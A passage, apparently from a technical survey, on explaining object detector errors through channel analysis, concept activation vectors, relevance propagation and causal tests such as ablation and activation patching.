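The resemblance affects which layers are worth monitoring. Near the output, the features of a confident false positive have to resemble those of a correct detection, because the head computes the high score from them. Features in earlier layers have gone through less of this processing. In the DETR examples, the features of the wrong class emerged mainly in the later stages, so a monitor that reads both an early and a late stage might catch a false fire hydrant that appears only in the late one. However,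 correct detections also change between stages, as the giraffe and the suit show, so the monitor would have to learn which changes are normal.

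## Identifying what the channels respond to

A heat map marks the regions that influenced a box, but it doesn't identify the pattern the detector found there. If the hot region of a "horse" box covers both the animal's back and its rider's legs, either could have produced the score. Channels can help separate the two, because each one applies the same filter to every image. To conclude that the detector relied on the rider rather than the horse, a researcher has to find out what a channel responds to and how much it contributed to that box.

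### Ranking image regions by one unit

Girshick and colleagues found out what single units respond to by treating each one as a detector. They chose a unit (one channel at one position of the six-by-six grid) in R-CNN's last max-pooling layer. They computed its activation for about 10 million candidate regions, ranked the regions by activation, removed overlapping ones and looked at the top 16.

Some units responded to obvious subjects, such as people or text. Others responded to red blobs, shiny reflections or triangular structures with windows, and one responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The team displayed the regions separately because averaging them would have hidden these differences. Interpreting the pictures still involves some guesswork, because a unit in this layer can draw on a 195 by 195 pixel area of the 227 by 227 pixel input.

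Looking at a channel's strongest 16 of 10 million regions also reveals little about how it responds to the rest. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) pointed out in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* that a channel whose ten strongest inputs are all cats may still ignore most other cats. They looked for channels that respond strongly to every member of a class and to nothing else. For each of the 256 channels in the same pooling layer, they took the maximum activation over all positions, ranked annotated objects by this number and computed the average precision for each of 20 classes. Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a channel that came close.

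They then measured how many channels a classifier needs to recognize each class. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 channels, sorted the channels by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few.

| Class | Channels for 50% of the full performance | Channels for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 2 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 30 |
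| Cow | 10 | 50 |
| Boat | 15 | 80 |

Only certain numbers of channels were tested, so a result of 80 means that the class needed more than 50 and at most 80. Most classes needed 30 to 40 channels to reach 90 percent. A single channel is therefore unlikely to explain why a detector missed a boat, though it is more likely to explain a missed pedestrian.

The strength of the responses affected detection accuracy less than which channels responded and where. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation with 1, the detector's mAP fell only from 47.6 to 45.7. When they kept the strengths but reduced each channel to its maximum, discarding location, mAP fell to 25.4.

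### Concept activation vectors

If the information about a concept is spread over many channels, a researcher can look for a combination of channels instead. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The method has five steps:

1. Collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
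2. Record one layer's activations for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
5. Compute how a small step in that direction would change an output *Y*:

$$S = v \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}$$

Suppose a layer has two channels, *v* is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradients of the "zebra" score are 0.5 and −0.1. The sensitivity *S* is then 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, so more "stripes" in the activations would raise the score. A positive sensitivity doesn't show that the image contains stripes, but the researcher can check for them by applying the classifier from step 3 to the image's activations.

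An image classifier has one score per class, but a detector has class scores for every box. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, therefore take the gradient of a chosen box's class score. The box can be a false positive. For instance, when Zhao and Chan's detector labelled the metal frame of a bed as a bench, a researcher could have tested whether the "bench" score was sensitive to a "metal bars" concept. For a missed object, Mikriukov and colleagues use the score of the box that best overlaps the object among the detector's unfiltered boxes.

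They also tested whether repeated training produces the same vector. They cut patches showing heads, torsos and legs from COCO photographs, placed them on random noise, and trained 15 vectors per concept for each layer of three detectors. Their stability measure multiplies the vectors' average F1 score at recognising the concept by their average cosine similarity to one another. In the earliest YOLOv5 layer they tested, stability was 0.20 for vectors trained on full activation maps and 0.73 for those trained on channel means. Deeper in the network, vectors from the full maps recognised the concepts well, with an F1 of 0.94, but their average similarity was only 0.66. Two such vectors could both recognise legs but lead to different conclusions about whether a detected box depended on the legs.

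These tests were easier than a street scene. The people in the source photographs filled boxes of at least 20,000 pixels, while the pedestrian beside the van fills a box of 9,000 even in the enlarged image. The random-noise background also had none of the things that usually surround legs.

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs can learn a concept's usual surroundings instead of the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected images that concept classifiers had wrongly accepted. The "building" classifier seemed to rely on the sky, and the "car" classifier accepted roads and buildings. A vector for "shadow" could likewise point partly towards parked vans if the example photographs with deep shadows contained more vans than the other examples.

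The choice of statistical test also affects which concepts appear to influence a network. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) tested texture and colour concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as great white sharks. It found an influence at every layer with Kim and colleagues' original test, but none with its own stricter test. Researchers who want to attribute a detector's error to a concept should therefore also test some concepts that couldn't plausibly have caused the error.

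### Tracing one box's score back to the channels

Concept vectors require the researcher to guess the concept in advance. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, start from the box instead and look for the channels that contributed to it. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output score among the units that produced it. It begins with the class score of one box, ignores all other outputs, and works backwards one layer at a time. If unit *j* has relevance $R_j$, the share that goes to unit *i* in the layer below is

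$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, its activation times the connecting weight. If *j* has a relevance of 2 and receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 1.5 and 0.5. Each unit adds up the shares it receives from above, and the sum over all positions of a feature map gives the relevance of that channel. Negative contributions can make $z_j$ very small and the shares enormous, so there are several variants of the rule that treat them differently.

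Relevance and activation can give very different rankings, because a detector computes its feature maps for the whole photograph before it scores any box. Suppose a photograph shows a horse, its rider and a hurdle, and three channels respond as follows:

| Channel responds to | Activation | Relevance for the "horse" box |
|---|---|---|
| Riding helmets | 9 | 0.1 |
| Manes | 4 | 1.5 |
| Vertical bars | 3 | 0.8 |

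The helmet channel is the most active because the rider is in the picture, but it hardly affects the horse's score. It would matter for the "person" box. The vertical-bar channel does contribute to the horse's score, although the bars it responds to belong to the hurdle. Dreyer and colleagues found such a channel in a segmentation network.

To see where a channel found its pattern, researchers repeat the backward pass and let relevance through only that channel, which produces a separate heat map. To identify the pattern, they collect other images in which the channel had high relevance, and a person then names it. The claim "the detector relied on the rider, not the horse" would need support from both the heat maps and the collected images. For the channels most relevant to the "horse" box, the heat maps would highlight the rider and the collected images would show people, while the channels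 for manes or hooves would have little relevance.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the rankings by switching off the highest-ranked channels first and measuring how far the score fell. In the table, a higher effect means that the channels ranked highest had more influence on the score. The last two columns give the share of channels that account for 80 percent of the total attribution.

| Ranking by | Effect, YOLOv5 | Effect, YOLOv6 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv5 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv6 |
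|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.49 | 0.82 | 68.3% | 45.9% |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 1.10 | 36.7% | 28.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.81 | 1.11 | 25.0% | 13.8% |
| Relevance (LRP-ε variant) | 2.43 | 1.42 | 34.9% | 23.1% |

Relevance works best for both detectors, and activation works worst. Even with relevance, it would typically take over a hundred channels to account for 80 percent of the attribution in a 512-channel YOLOv6 layer. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that most classes need many channels. A statement such as "the detector relied on the rider" therefore summarizes the strongest contributions, and the weaker ones may together matter just as much.

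### Context that the detector uses

The heat maps for single channels also show how much a detector depends on an object's surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues define a channel's context score as the share of its positive attribution that falls outside the object's box, averaged over *n* images:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p \notin \text{box}} a^{+}_{p,i}(x_j)}{\sum_{p} a^{+}_{p,i}(x_j)}$$

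where $a^{+}_{p,i}(x_j)$ is the positive attribution of channel *i* at position *p* in image $x_j$. A score of 0 means that the channel used only the object, and 1 that it used only the background. Plain activations exaggerate this score. A YOLOv6 channel for the spotted skin of giraffes is active on every giraffe in a herd, so most of its activation lies outside any one giraffe's box.

To validate the scores, the team replaced backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The relevance-based context scores correlated with these changes at 0.69, slightly better than the 0.65 for scores from plain activations. For YOLOv6, the typical gap between the score and the measured change was 17 percentage points with relevance and 41 with activations. Activations are thus nearly as good as relevance for ranking channels by their use of context,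 but worse for estimating how much context they use.

Dreyer and colleagues found channels in YOLOv6 that responded to kites, horses, beaches and the splashing water around surfboards, and that supported detections of "person". Frisbee detections used channels that responded to dogs. When they removed the dog from one photograph and filled the gap, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent in photographs with a dog and made no significant difference in those without one. Removing the dog had a larger effect, which suggests that other channels also carried information about the dog, or that the edit changed more than the dog.

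The detector relied more on people to detect surfboards than on surfboards to detect people. In the training data, 97 percent of the images with a surfboard also contained a person, but only 5 percent of those with a person contained a surfboard. A detector trained on such data may well miss a surfboard leaning against a wall with no person nearby. The dependence raises accuracy as long as new photographs resemble the training images, since a person standing on the water is good evidence for a surfboard.

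### Encoder errors and head errors

Relevance shows which channels a score came from, but not whether the features were wrong or the head used good features incorrectly. Miller and colleagues' five failure mechanisms don't make this distinction either. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, try to make it for a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They divide the network into an encoder, which includes everything up to the global average pooling, and a head, which is a single linear layer.

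As a reference they use CLIP, a vision-language model trained to give a photograph and its caption similar lists of numbers. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its list with those of captions such as "An image of a truck". For each photograph that ResNet-18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right, Hu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Record the 512 numbers that the encoder outputs.
2. Convert them into CLIP's format with a linear map, *Mz* + *d*, trained to reproduce CLIP's own numbers for the same photographs.
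3. Find the class caption closest to the result.
4. If it names the right class, the encoder preserved the necessary information, so count a head error. If not, count an encoder error.

Two misclassified images of ships illustrate the difference. The first is an encoder error, because its converted features were closest to "frog". The second image's converted features were closest to "ship", but the classifier's own head predicted "dog".

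ResNet-18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and the method divided those 145 into 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors. ResNet-18 misclassified 28 of the 502 trucks. CLIP classified 22 of these correctly, and the method divided those 22 into 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors.

Hu and colleagues then looked for the concepts behind the truck errors. For every pair of 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "text", "wings" and "tail", they checked which was closer to an image's converted features. For a truck, "wheels" should be closer than "wings". They compared how often each such statement held for correctly classified and misclassified trucks. In the head errors, this frequency differed by more than 0.2 for only two of the 72 statements that should hold for trucks: "wheels" over "wings" and "text" over "tail". In the encoder errors, it differed by 0.25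 to 0.45 for ten statements, most of which involved wheels or text. The team concludes that the model has particular trouble with images containing wheels or text.

Eight images are very few for this conclusion. Each image changes a proportion by 0.125, so two images can produce a difference of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the difference was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. Hu and colleagues take this as support for their classification of the errors. But random variation alone would make the differences about 1.3 times as large with 8 images as with 14, which could account for much of the gap between the two averages. The comparison is also partly circular, because an error counts as an encoder error only if its converted features no longer resemble a truck.

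A better check was to damage the network on purpose. With random weights in a few units throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. With random weights in the head, it attributed 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. A third test damaged only one late block of the encoder, and the method attributed 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the head, so it misplaced 72 percent of them. Perhaps the damaged features still separated the classes, but in a form that the old head couldn't use. Some of the 84 original head errors could have the same cause. Conversely, the linear map reproduces CLIP's numbers imperfectly, and the method would count a bad conversion as an encoder error.

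The concept comparisons also did poorly as an error monitor. Over all classes, they flagged 16 percent of the misclassified images and 5 percent of the correctly classified ones. The published rates for the individual classes range from 50 to 100 percent, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 16 percent.

Several things would have to change before the method could explain a detector's errors:

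- The unit would be a candidate box instead of a photograph. A researcher would pool the features inside the box, give CLIP the same part of the image, and train the map on many such pairs.
- The detector's features for a box include information from outside it, but CLIP would see only the crop. A wider crop would reduce this mismatch and bring in other objects.
- CLIP would need a way to choose "background", which no single caption describes well.
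- For a missed object, the researcher would again have to use a discarded candidate box. Proposal failures and errors in the position of a box would need categories of their own.

CLIP must also recognise the object. It might miss the pedestrian in the van's shadow for the same reason the detector did, and the method would then exclude that image, as it excluded 18 of the 163 misclassified images. But where CLIP succeeds, the result could show whether "background classification" began in the backbone or in the classifier.

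### Whether one channel has one meaning

Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as a separate concept. Many researchers have doubted that this is possible, because some channels respond to things that seem unrelated. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision models that respond to both "poetry" and "dice", and R-CNN's unit for dog faces and dot arrays looks like another case. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has channels by using a combination of channels for each feature. For example, two channels can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart, with some interference between them. Each channel then contributes to more than one feature, so no single label describes it.

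Some of the evidence for this view comes from convolutional image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. The autoencoders split some mixed channels into purer features and revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single channels. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the premise that one unit can encode several unrelated features, and separates those features by the circuits of earlier units that feed into the unit.

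In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. The best-known mixed channel, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the channel also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it.

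Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the channels in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser channels, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict more channels that mix unrelated things. Earlier, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* similarly found most units readily interpretable in a version of CLIP built on an enlarged ResNet-50, though many responded to several distinct cases of one theme.

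The rest of the 2026 evidence concerns language models, so its figures cannot be carried over to the channels of an image detector. Cammarata estimates that, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90 percent of units in Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes language-model units as sparse and easy to summarise. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. It found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A unit could still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions, so this result does not show that each unit has only one meaning.

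Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda adds that understanding part of what a unit does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. The first objection is serious for the V shape, since a person who already knows which images activate a channel most can usually find something those images share. A stronger test would be to predict the channel's activation on new images from the label alone.

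For convolutional classifiers, Cammarata's retraining experiment is the best evidence that mixed channels are avoidable. It doesn't show how common they are in existing detectors, because the original InceptionV1 architecture still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it. Dreyer and colleagues' YOLOv6 results include one suggestive case, a channel for wavy texture that contributes to detecting beds through their blankets, birds through their feathers and boats through the water around them. Those three classes would look like an arbitrary mixture if they were listed without the texture that connects them.

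Even if every channel had one meaning, most classes would still depend on dozens of channels, so a single channel would rarely be enough to explain a detection. The choice of label for each channel would still matter. If a detector reported a car at the corner of a pool table, and the V-shape channel had high relevance for that box, the label "V shape" would suggest which part of the photograph to change, while "car front" would only repeat the detector's mistake.

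## Checking that an explanation names a cause

A channel can be active whenever a detector misses pedestrians without causing the misses. Darkness changes many activations and also makes people harder to detect, so any channel that responds to darkness will tend to correlate with missed pedestrians, even if the detector's head doesn't use it. Crowding and distance can also be shared causes, or confounders, of this kind.

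Suppose a detector makes errors in 40 percent of 1,000 dark frames and 10 percent of 1,000 bright ones. One channel is strongly active in 90 percent of the dark frames and 10 percent of the bright ones, and within each group its activity is unrelated to the errors.

| Frames | Channel active | Channel quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 360 errors in 900 frames | 40 errors in 100 frames |
| Bright | 10 errors in 100 frames | 90 errors in 900 frames |
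| All | 370 errors in 1,000 frames | 130 errors in 1,000 frames |

Errors are almost three times as common when the channel is active, and a monitor that used only this channel would have an AUROC of 0.66. But among the dark frames, the error rate is 40 percent whether or not the channel is active.

*Autoencoder based approach for the mitigation of spurious correlations* (2024) concerns a YOLOv5 model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. A network built on the model's backbone responded to patches of bright sunlight as well as to wheat, and the researchers offer this as an explanation of the model's errors. But glare could make wheat heads harder for any detector to find, so these responses may not be what causes the errors. The explanation would be more convincing if the sunlit patches produced stronger responses in images with errors than in equally sunny images without errors.

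An experimenter can look for a real cause by matching cases, randomising the network's weights, editing the image, silencing channels or replacing activations. The evidence gets stronger roughly in that order, as the experimenter intervenes closer to the suspected activation.

### Matching cases

A researcher can match each missed pedestrian with a detected one of similar height in pixels, darkness and crowding by other objects, then compare the channel's activations inside the two annotated boxes. If the difference between misses and detections disappears after matching, the signature only indicated size, darkness or crowding.

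*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, takes two precautions that would also suit detectors. It selects candidate features on one part of the data and re-evaluates them on another, and it compares each candidate with features that are active about as often. The first precaution matters because a backbone stage can have 2,048 channels, and about 20 of them would pass a test at the 1 percent significance level even if none were related to the errors.

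Matching can't account for a condition that nobody recorded, such as motion blur. It can also hide a real cause. If darkness leads to misses by changing one channel, two equally dark pedestrians will have similar activations in that channel, so the channel will look irrelevant. Matching on the detector's confidence would be worse, since the confidence is computed from the activations.

### Randomising the weights

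A heat map that explains what a detector has learned should change if the detector loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed the heat map. In a second version of the test, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels. Some existing methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor the labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which can look convincing although it involves no training.

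Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both versions to convolutional detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They randomised the weights of Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0 in steps, starting with the last layers. They made saliency maps with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which both trace a score back to single pixels, and with a smoothed version of each. They then used six visual criteria, such as whether the random network's map still showed edges, to judge how much the maps had changed.

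EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 out of 7 with all four methods, and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation. Its maps had a checkerboard pattern that remained when all the weights were random and raised the measured similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. Whether a method passes depends on how much the maps are required to change. Padmanabhan and colleagues first state that every method passes, because all the maps changed, but later conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 yields explanations that pass both versions of the test. They examined just 15 images for the weight test.

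The choice of images can also determine whether a method passes the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tasks confounded the test, so some failures may not reflect flaws in the methods. For instance, if an image contains one object on a plain background, the maps of a trained and a random network may both mark the object because there is little else to mark. Guided backpropagation passes their version of the test, which combines several objects or parts of objects in one image.

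A heat map that passes the randomisation test depends on the model's weights, but it can still mark the wrong region. In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) compared their own heat maps for the original and randomised DETR models. They found rank correlations of −0.03 and −0.01, where 1 would mean the same ranking of regions, so their maps clearly depend on the weights.

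The same idea could provide a control for an error monitor. A researcher could train the monitor on activations from a copy of the backbone with random weights, while keeping the real detector's error labels. If the AUROC hardly fell, the signature would mostly reflect the images and not what the detector had learned. Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test with a separate image classifier, which predicted errors on KITTI almost as well as the detector's own activations did.

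### Deleting and inserting image regions

If a heat map is right about which regions influenced a detection, removing them should change the detection. The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues adapted to detectors, works as follows:

1. Rank the regions of the image from hottest to coolest.
2. Cover the hottest region with a uniform colour, run the detector, and record how closely its best candidate box still matches the original detection.
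3. Continue until nothing is left of the image, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds regions in order, beginning with those the map ranks highest. A good map gives a small area under the score curve for deletion and a large one for insertion. If covering random regions of the same size lowers the score as much as covering the highest-ranked ones, that counts against the map.

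A heat map that correctly explains a detector's class label can still be wrong about the box. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) therefore tracked the class probability separately from the box's position and size. They compared four heat-map methods on three convolutional detectors, and no method was clearly the best at explaining both.

Many explanations of individual errors haven't gone through even this test. In one *DExT* example, EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat. The heat map marked parts of the dog and a striped pattern along its body, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mistaken the stripes for a long tail. Covering the stripes would be an easy way to check this. If the "cat" score stayed high, the supposed tail couldn't be the reason for the error.

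In *Explain to Fix*, Gudovskiy, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2018) examined a bus that an SSD detector missed because its confidence was 48 percent, just below the 50 percent cut-off. Their heat map marked a car in front of the bus as evidence against the bus detection. They checked their method only by correlating its maps with those of other explanation methods, which could share the same mistake. Deleting the car from the image wouldn't settle this case either, because part of the bus would still be hidden. An experimenter would have to paint in the hidden part to find out whether the car itself interfered or too little of the bus was visible.

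### Deletion and insertion scores on detector failures

Yamauchi and colleagues have tested heat maps on a larger number of errors. Their method, VX-CODE, divides the image into patches and looks for patches that matter in combination. If *f*(*S*) measures how well the detector reproduces its original detection when only the patches in *S* are visible, the interaction of two patches *a* and *b* is

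$$I(a,b) = f(\{a,b\}) - f(\{a\}) - f(\{b\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

In one of their examples, a detector labelled a dog as a bird, apparently because of the sky behind it. Suppose the dog alone gives *f* = 0.2, the sky alone 0.1, both together 0.7 and a blank image 0. The interaction is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.4, so most of the support for "bird" comes from the combination. A method that scores each patch separately could easily miss the sky's contribution.

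Computing all the interactions would take too long, so VX-CODE builds up the image by adding, at each step, the patch or small group of patches that raises *f* the most. A second version removes patches to lower *f*. The table gives the areas for 200 DETR detections with the wrong class and 200 with a badly placed box. SSGrad-CAM++ is an earlier method by Yamauchi.

| Method | Wrong class: insertion | Wrong class: deletion | Bad box: insertion | Bad box: deletion |
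|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.413 | 0.243 | 0.553 | 0.198 |
| D-RISE | 0.627 | 0.256 | 0.759 | 0.133 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.647 | 0.220 | 0.766 | 0.120 |
| VX-CODE, one patch per step | 0.707 | 0.177 | 0.780 | 0.079 |
| VX-CODE, three patches per step | 0.738 | 0.168 | 0.787 | 0.078 |

VX-CODE has the best score in every column, partly because it picks the patches that raise *f* the most at each step, and the insertion test measures how fast *f* rises. It also uses separate rankings for insertion and deletion, whereas the other methods have to use the same map for both. The scores show that a few patches are often enough to reproduce an error, but not that the detector would have labelled the dog correctly in front of a hedge.

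Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, come closer to that question because they search for regions that produce the right answer. They worked with Grounding DINO, a transformer-based detector. Their method cuts the image into about 100 regions that follow visible outlines, then adds regions one at a time to maximise

$$F(S) = q(S) + 1 - q(V \setminus S)$$

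where *V* is the set of all regions and *q* is the highest product of IoU and class score that any candidate box achieves for the annotated object. The first term rewards regions that are sufficient to find the object, and the rest rewards regions whose removal makes the detector lose it.

An error counts as explained if the detector, shown only a limited part of the image, gives the right class with an IoU above 0.5 and a score above its usual cut-off. Chen and colleagues used the rare classes from LVIS, an image dataset with 1,203 classes.

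| Errors | ODAM | D-RISE | Visual Precision Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, COCO | 33.0% | 50.3% | 69.7% |
| Missed object, COCO | 13.8% | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| Wrong class, LVIS | 9.2% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| Missed object, LVIS | 4.7% | 18.7% | 30.1% |

In 41 percent of the misses on COCO, hiding part of the picture made the detector find the object. Something in the hidden part had probably interfered, and the visible part contained enough information. For the other 59 percent, the features may have been too weak, or the search may have failed to find a combination that works.

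The success rates probably overestimate how often the surroundings cause an error. The search considers up to 5,050 sets of regions and is guided by the annotated box and class, so some successes may be flukes. Because the regions follow outlines, the visible part can also form a silhouette of the object, which is a clue that the original photograph didn't contain. A control would run the same search for a wrong answer, such as "bicycle" in the pedestrian's box. If that search succeeded nearly as often, the original successes would be weak evidence that the surroundings caused the errors.

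### When edited images mislead

The marker experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues shows how the deletion score can favour an incomplete explanation. They trained a DETR on images with a square marker just outside the upper right corner of each annotated object. They left objects without a marker unannotated, so the detector learned to treat them as background. The detector scored 83.4 mAP on test images with markers and 34.7 on the same kind of images without them. A complete explanation of its detections therefore has to include both the object and the marker.

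For aeroplanes, D-RISE had a better deletion score than VX-CODE (0.014 against 0.034), although its maps tended to highlight only the marker. When a detection needs two things, removing either one destroys it, so a region can pass the deletion test and still be only part of the cause. The insertion test exposed the missing part, with D-RISE scoring worse than VX-CODE (0.680 against 0.891).

A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in the training data, so if the score falls, the detector may be responding to the patches rather than to the loss of what they cover. Yamauchi and colleagues got nearly the same scores with blurred patches as with black ones, which is reassuring for their comparison, but a half-blurred photograph of a street is also unlike any ordinary photograph.

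Covering regions is also the wrong way to test some explanations. To test whether the shadow hid the pedestrian, an experimenter has to brighten the shaded patch. A useful control is to brighten an equally large patch elsewhere, in case any change to the image can raise a borderline score above the cut-off. Another is to darken pedestrians of similar size that the detector does find. If it still finds all of them at the same level of darkness, the shadow can't be the whole explanation.

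### Silencing channels

Image edits show what in the scene mattered, but not which activations carried the effect. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a unit, extracted from Grounding DINO's activations, that responds strongly to candidate boxes containing hands, and suggests that the detector might sometimes use hands as a shortcut. One could test this by silencing the unit (ablation) and checking whether the detections change.

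For a false positive, the experimenter runs the detector twice on the same image, once normally and once with the suspected channel set to a fixed value. If a channel for metal bars caused the false "bench" on a bed frame, holding it at that value should lower the "bench" score. The explanation fails if the score stays the same, or if doing the same to other channels lowers it just as much.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) includes a good control, though in a language model. Silencing nine selected features reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while silencing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6 percent on average. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds a check for side effects, tested on a small artificial network, which divides the change in the intended output by the average change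 in all the others. If silencing the bar channel lowers the "bench" score by 0.30 and the scores of other boxes by 0.03 on average, the ratio is 10. A ratio near 1 would mean the intervention had merely damaged the detector.

The replacement value also affects the result. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), setting components to zero can cause disruptions that never occur naturally, and an alternative is to use the channel's average over the training data. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the most common value instead and describes the choice as unsettled. In a convolutional detector, zero is a natural value for a channel that is inactive in most images, but for a channel whose activation is always around 3, it is an extreme value that later layers have never received.

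Silencing can also miss a real cause. If two channels carry the same information, the detector may need only one of them, so both look unimportant when silenced separately. And if the detector fails to detect a pedestrian because a "legs" channel is too weak, silencing that channel can't correct the error.

Few studies have disabled parts of a detector to understand it. Dreyer and colleagues did so with channels in YOLO models, including the dog channels that supported frisbee detections, but mainly to check explanations of ordinary detections. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) examined three DETR-type detectors in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*. They set 5 to 50 percent of the weights in one type of component to zero, using 100 random selections at each level. Zeroing half of the weights in DETR's encoder attention lowered its box accuracy by 39 points and its classification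 score by 29. Doing the same to the attention among the decoder's queries had almost no effect.

These are averages over a whole dataset, so they don't explain why the detector missed a particular object. When Hütten and colleagues removed 30 percent of the weights from the attention that links DETR's decoder to the image, one block at a time, the classification score rose by up to 1.3 points. Random damage can evidently correct some mistakes, so a researcher who silences a channel and sees an error disappear needs to know how often silencing a randomly chosen channel does the same.

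### Replacing activations from a matched success

The strongest test, usually called activation patching, replaces the suspected activations of a failed case with those of a similar case that succeeded. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it on a network that classifies particle collisions. The researchers run the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, copy one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. There seems to be no published study that does this for the errors of an object detector, but the procedure for the missed pedestrian would be straightforward:

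1. Find an edit that makes the detector succeed, such as brightening the patch around the pedestrian.
2. Record the activations for the original and the edited photograph.
3. Run the detector on the original again, but give the suspected channel its values from the edited photograph in the cells that cover the pedestrian.
4. Compare the "person" scores for the same candidate box in all three runs.

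The share of the lost score that returns is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{failed}}}{Y_{\text{success}} - Y_{\text{failed}}}$$

If the score is 0.15 in the dark photograph, 0.75 in the brightened one and 0.60 after the replacement, the recovery is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. That would be strong evidence that the channel carried most of the shadow's effect. Copying the channel's activations from the dark photograph into the brightened one should then make the detector miss the pedestrian. The explanation fails if the recovery is near zero, or if replacing other channels that changed by a similar amount restores the score just as much.

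Using two versions of one photograph keeps the pedestrian in the same grid cells. If the success came from a different photograph, with a box of another size or position, the legs would be where the head should be. The clean and noisy COCO images from Theodoridis and colleagues' second experiment would also be suitable pairs.

The experimenter must replace only a small part of the activations. Copying the whole first stage of a ResNet backbone would always give a recovery of 1, because all later activations are computed from its output. A low recovery can also mislead, because the feature pyramid combines several stages. If the experimenter replaces activations only in the last stage, activations from the dark version still reach the head through the other stages, so a low recovery wouldn't prove that the last stage was irrelevant.

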